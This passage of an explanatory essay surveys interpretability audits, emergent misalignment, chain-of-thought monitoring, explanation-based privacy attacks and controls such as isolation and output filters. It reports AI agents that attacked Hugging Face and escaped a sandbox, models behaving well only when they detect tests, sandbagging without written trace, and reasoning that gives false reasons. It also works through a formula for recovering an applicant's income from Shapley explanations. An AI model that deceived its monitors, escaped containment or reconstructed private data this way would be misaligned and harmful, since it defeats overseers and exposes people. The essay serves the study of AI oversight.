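In practice, companies need to find faults that arose on their own, and the evidence that current tools can do this is even weaker. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from ordinary use of language models and searched for their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently suggested a range that the code did not produce.

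They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change particular behaviours. It could read the conversation and, in some trials, use one of three tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For the one tool whose outputs the researchers checked for this, the outputs explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

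Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to detect because they are out of place. If a model has learned to conceal a secret word, the word appears in its activations although nobody has mentioned it. A natural mistake usually comes from something already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. If they are right, success in an auditing game is weak evidence that a method can find ordinary errors. It may be better evidence that the method can find memorised records and backdoors, because a stranger's address is also out of place in a conversation about a late delivery, but the experiment did not test that.

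The test also excluded tools that alter activations, and it used questions that anyone with access to the model could answer by editing the prompt and seeing the result. Interpretability is supposed to be most useful for questions that can't be checked this way. Failure on the easier test suggests, but does not prove, that the tools would also fail on those questions.

### Tracing emergent misalignment to its source

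Emergent misalignment is the clearest case in which looking inside a model explained a surprising fault. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice had made models malicious in general, and researchers did not know why. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their activation had increased, steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

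They called the most powerful feature "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. This explains how training on insecure code could affect answers about marriage or money, since the training had strengthened a general pattern of villainous talk that the model already contained. The feature could also be used to detect misalignment. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, sometimes before their usual test questions revealed a problem. A developer who monitored it during training could have stopped early without first finding a question that exposed the misalignment.

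About 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a developer could have tried this without knowing that the toxic persona feature existed. It is harder to tell whether the misalignment was gone, because Dubiński's models also gave clean answers to the usual questions but misbehaved when asked about fishing or Python. Developers might be able to use the feature to check such a repair, provided that it also becomes active in the contexts where the misalignment survives.

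In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The researchers read the descriptions of the features that had changed most and picked about 30 per model to test. One in five of these could make a well-behaved model misbehave. The strongest, which responds to attempts to turn a chatbot into an "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Features picked at random from the same lists had almost no effect, so the descriptions are informative.

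In the best cases, steering brought the misalignment rate of misaligned models back down to about 1%. But subtracting some of the features that were best at causing misalignment failed to suppress it, and the features whose activity had risen most did not have the strongest effects. So an engineer would still have to find the right feature by trial and error.

### Internal evidence in system cards

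Developers have begun to use such readings in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues discuss two of Anthropic's, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). In both, Anthropic used interpretability tools on questions it had no other way to answer, such as whether a model was treating a conversation as a test without saying so. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass its tests and still misbehave in use.

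For the same reason, nobody can check the answers. Most of the examples in the two cards come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. These warnings are honest, but they mean that the readings can raise suspicions about a model more easily than they can rule them out.

Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its fine-tuning data paired translated questions with untranslated replies. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The cases are therefore weak evidence that engineers needed a tool to think of the right cause, though a tool may still help them choose between plausible guesses.

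### What written reasoning reveals

Anyone can read a model's chain of thought, so it is the easiest partial remedy for opacity. Chains of thought provided the best evidence of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They have also revealed emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, it sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it was adopting a "bad boy persona", and at other times it named characters from well-known jailbreaks.

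Wang, Bau and Wallace measured how often each medical model openly used its planted bias in its reasoning, and how well an auditor without white-box tools could identify that bias. The rank correlation between the two was 0.79, so black-box auditing tended to work better on models that openly used their bias more often.

Training can change a model's written reasoning, as it can any other output. Researchers trained the Pando models to give false reasons with complete confidence. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag can do so without writing about it first. Omissions and false reasons also occur without such training. In reasoning models, Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the visible reasoning. In some cases, the stated reasons were not the real ones.

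In September 2026 OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, meaning that someone who reads the reasoning is less able to tell what the model is doing or is about to do. A decline would weaken the safeguard that OpenAI has relied on since the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have caught the agents in that intrusion a day in advance, but this claim depends on the agents having written down their plans quite openly. A company that relies on such monitoring has to test it again with each new model.

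### What explanations give away

An explanation can cause privacy harm if it reaches the wrong person. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. Thirteen covered attempts to copy a model, nine covered attempts to work out whether a record had been in the training data, and four covered attempts to reconstruct someone's private information. One study belongs to two of these groups.

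The simplest reconstruction needs only school algebra. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a linear formula and tells each applicant how much each fact contributed to the score. A common way to calculate the contributions is to use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. For a linear formula with independent inputs, the contribution of fact i is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ),

where xᵢ is the applicant's figure, x̄ᵢ is the average applicant's and wᵢ is the weight. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can turn this around:

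xᵢ = x̄ᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ.

If every extra €1,000 of income adds two points to an applicant's score and the average income is €30,000, a report showing that her income earned her 20 points more than average reveals that she earns €40,000. She may have shown the report to someone believing that it described only the bank's reasoning. Differential privacy in training would not protect her, because her income can be worked out even if she was not in the training data. With more complicated models, attackers can usually recover only an approximate figure.

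The success of such attacks varies widely. Some services tell a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In one test, attackers who used this information could identify about 5% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records, but in several other tests they did hardly better than chance. Oksuz and colleagues also complain that many studies improved the attack method while adding the explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed. Most of the evidence concerns models that work with tables and images, and very little concerns chatbots.

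These attacks are a reason to be careful about who receives an explanation. A company's engineers can study a model's activations to look for leaks without revealing anything to customers. Withholding all explanations is not a complete defence, however, because attackers can sometimes construct their own from a model's ordinary answers. A less drastic measure is to cut down explanations or add noise to them, which in one of the reviewed studies reduced leaks about training data by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%.

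### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

An explanation is also supposed to help its reader decide when to trust a model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its estimate. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not make better use of them. Seeing the formula made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

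In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations do not always have this effect. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from an AI system. People relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation made an answer much easier to check. An employee who approves a chatbot's drafts would probably benefit from a link to the record that an address came from, because she could quickly compare the two.

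All three experiments involved ordinary users making decisions. They are evidence against the idea that showing people more of a model makes them better at supervising it, but they do not show whether an engineer with weeks to spend and access to the activations would find a leak sooner.

### The critics

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise the main programme of interpretability research. They argue that a large network is a complex system, and that nobody should expect to reduce its billions of weights to an account of mechanisms that keeps what matters and is short enough for a person to understand. They would rather study patterns across the whole network.

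The argument is strong against the hope of completely describing a model, which is more or less what Amodei has bet on, but it is much weaker against the methods that have worked best so far. A probe for deception, a gradient score or a toxic persona feature can be useful even when the rest of the network is not understood. Some of these methods are close to the high-level research that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

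Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a narrower criticism in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He expects the tools to be useful but never to justify high confidence that a model is safe, because a tool that finds nothing may simply have missed something. He thinks black-box methods have the same weakness, and he would combine both with other safeguards. The auditing experiments support both points. The blue team could not rule out hidden behaviour in the innocent models with either kind of method, and no tool in AuditBench found the hidden behaviour much more than half the time.

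Amodei could fairly answer that none of these experiments used a readable model. They used opaque models with a few partial tools, which may improve. The poor results therefore cannot refute his claim that the risks would be easier to address if people could read the models. But the claim has no experimental support for now, and a company that has to protect its customers this year has to rely on the tools available now.

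### Controls that work on an unreadable model

The company with the support chatbot also has measures that do not require it to understand the model. It can run the model in isolation, where it cannot reach the internet or other systems. It can restrict the model's permissions to the records and tools that a task needs. It can also put a filter between the model and the customer to check each reply. Each of these, like each way of looking inside, acts on a different part of the chain:

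| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| White-box audit before launch | A hidden fault going unnoticed | Faults the tools miss, and the work of repair |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Misbehaviour in progress, if somebody reacts | Anything the reasoning omits |
| Isolation | Misbehaviour reaching outside systems | The fault itself, and flaws in the barrier |
| Restricted permissions | Use of records and tools the task does not need | Memorised records, and misuse of what the task does need |
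| Output filter | Recognisable private data in a reply | Data in an unexpected form, and actions taken through tools |

The right choice depends on where the chatbot got the stranger's address. If it looked the address up in the order database, restricting each conversation to the logged-in customer's record removes that route. If the address is in the model's weights, the restriction does not help, because the model can produce the address without looking it up. A filter that compares every address in a reply with the one on the customer's account would catch most such leaks. A chatbot that talks to the public cannot be fully isolated.

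None of these controls removes the address from the model. It would still be there if the company later published the weights or connected the model to a new product without the filter. To prevent that, the company needs either to have kept the tickets out of the training data or to have an unlearning method that works and a way to confirm that it worked. Better interpretability would be most useful for that confirmation, since today's relearning tests can show that unlearning failed but not that it succeeded.

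The controls can also fail. In the earlier worked example, restricting the output did better than interpretability tools only under the assumption that it blocked nine out of ten leaks. OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that was supposed to block everything. As models get better at finding flaws in such barriers, the barriers need to be tested as thoroughly as the models.

Many developers have yet to fix basic security problems in their AI agents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that an automated scan of six prominent open-source projects for building agents flagged 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. Such scans raise false alarms, and only 134 of the findings were in the highest-confidence group. But the findings concern ordinary code and settings, so developers could find and correct any real weaknesses without knowing how the model inside the agent works.
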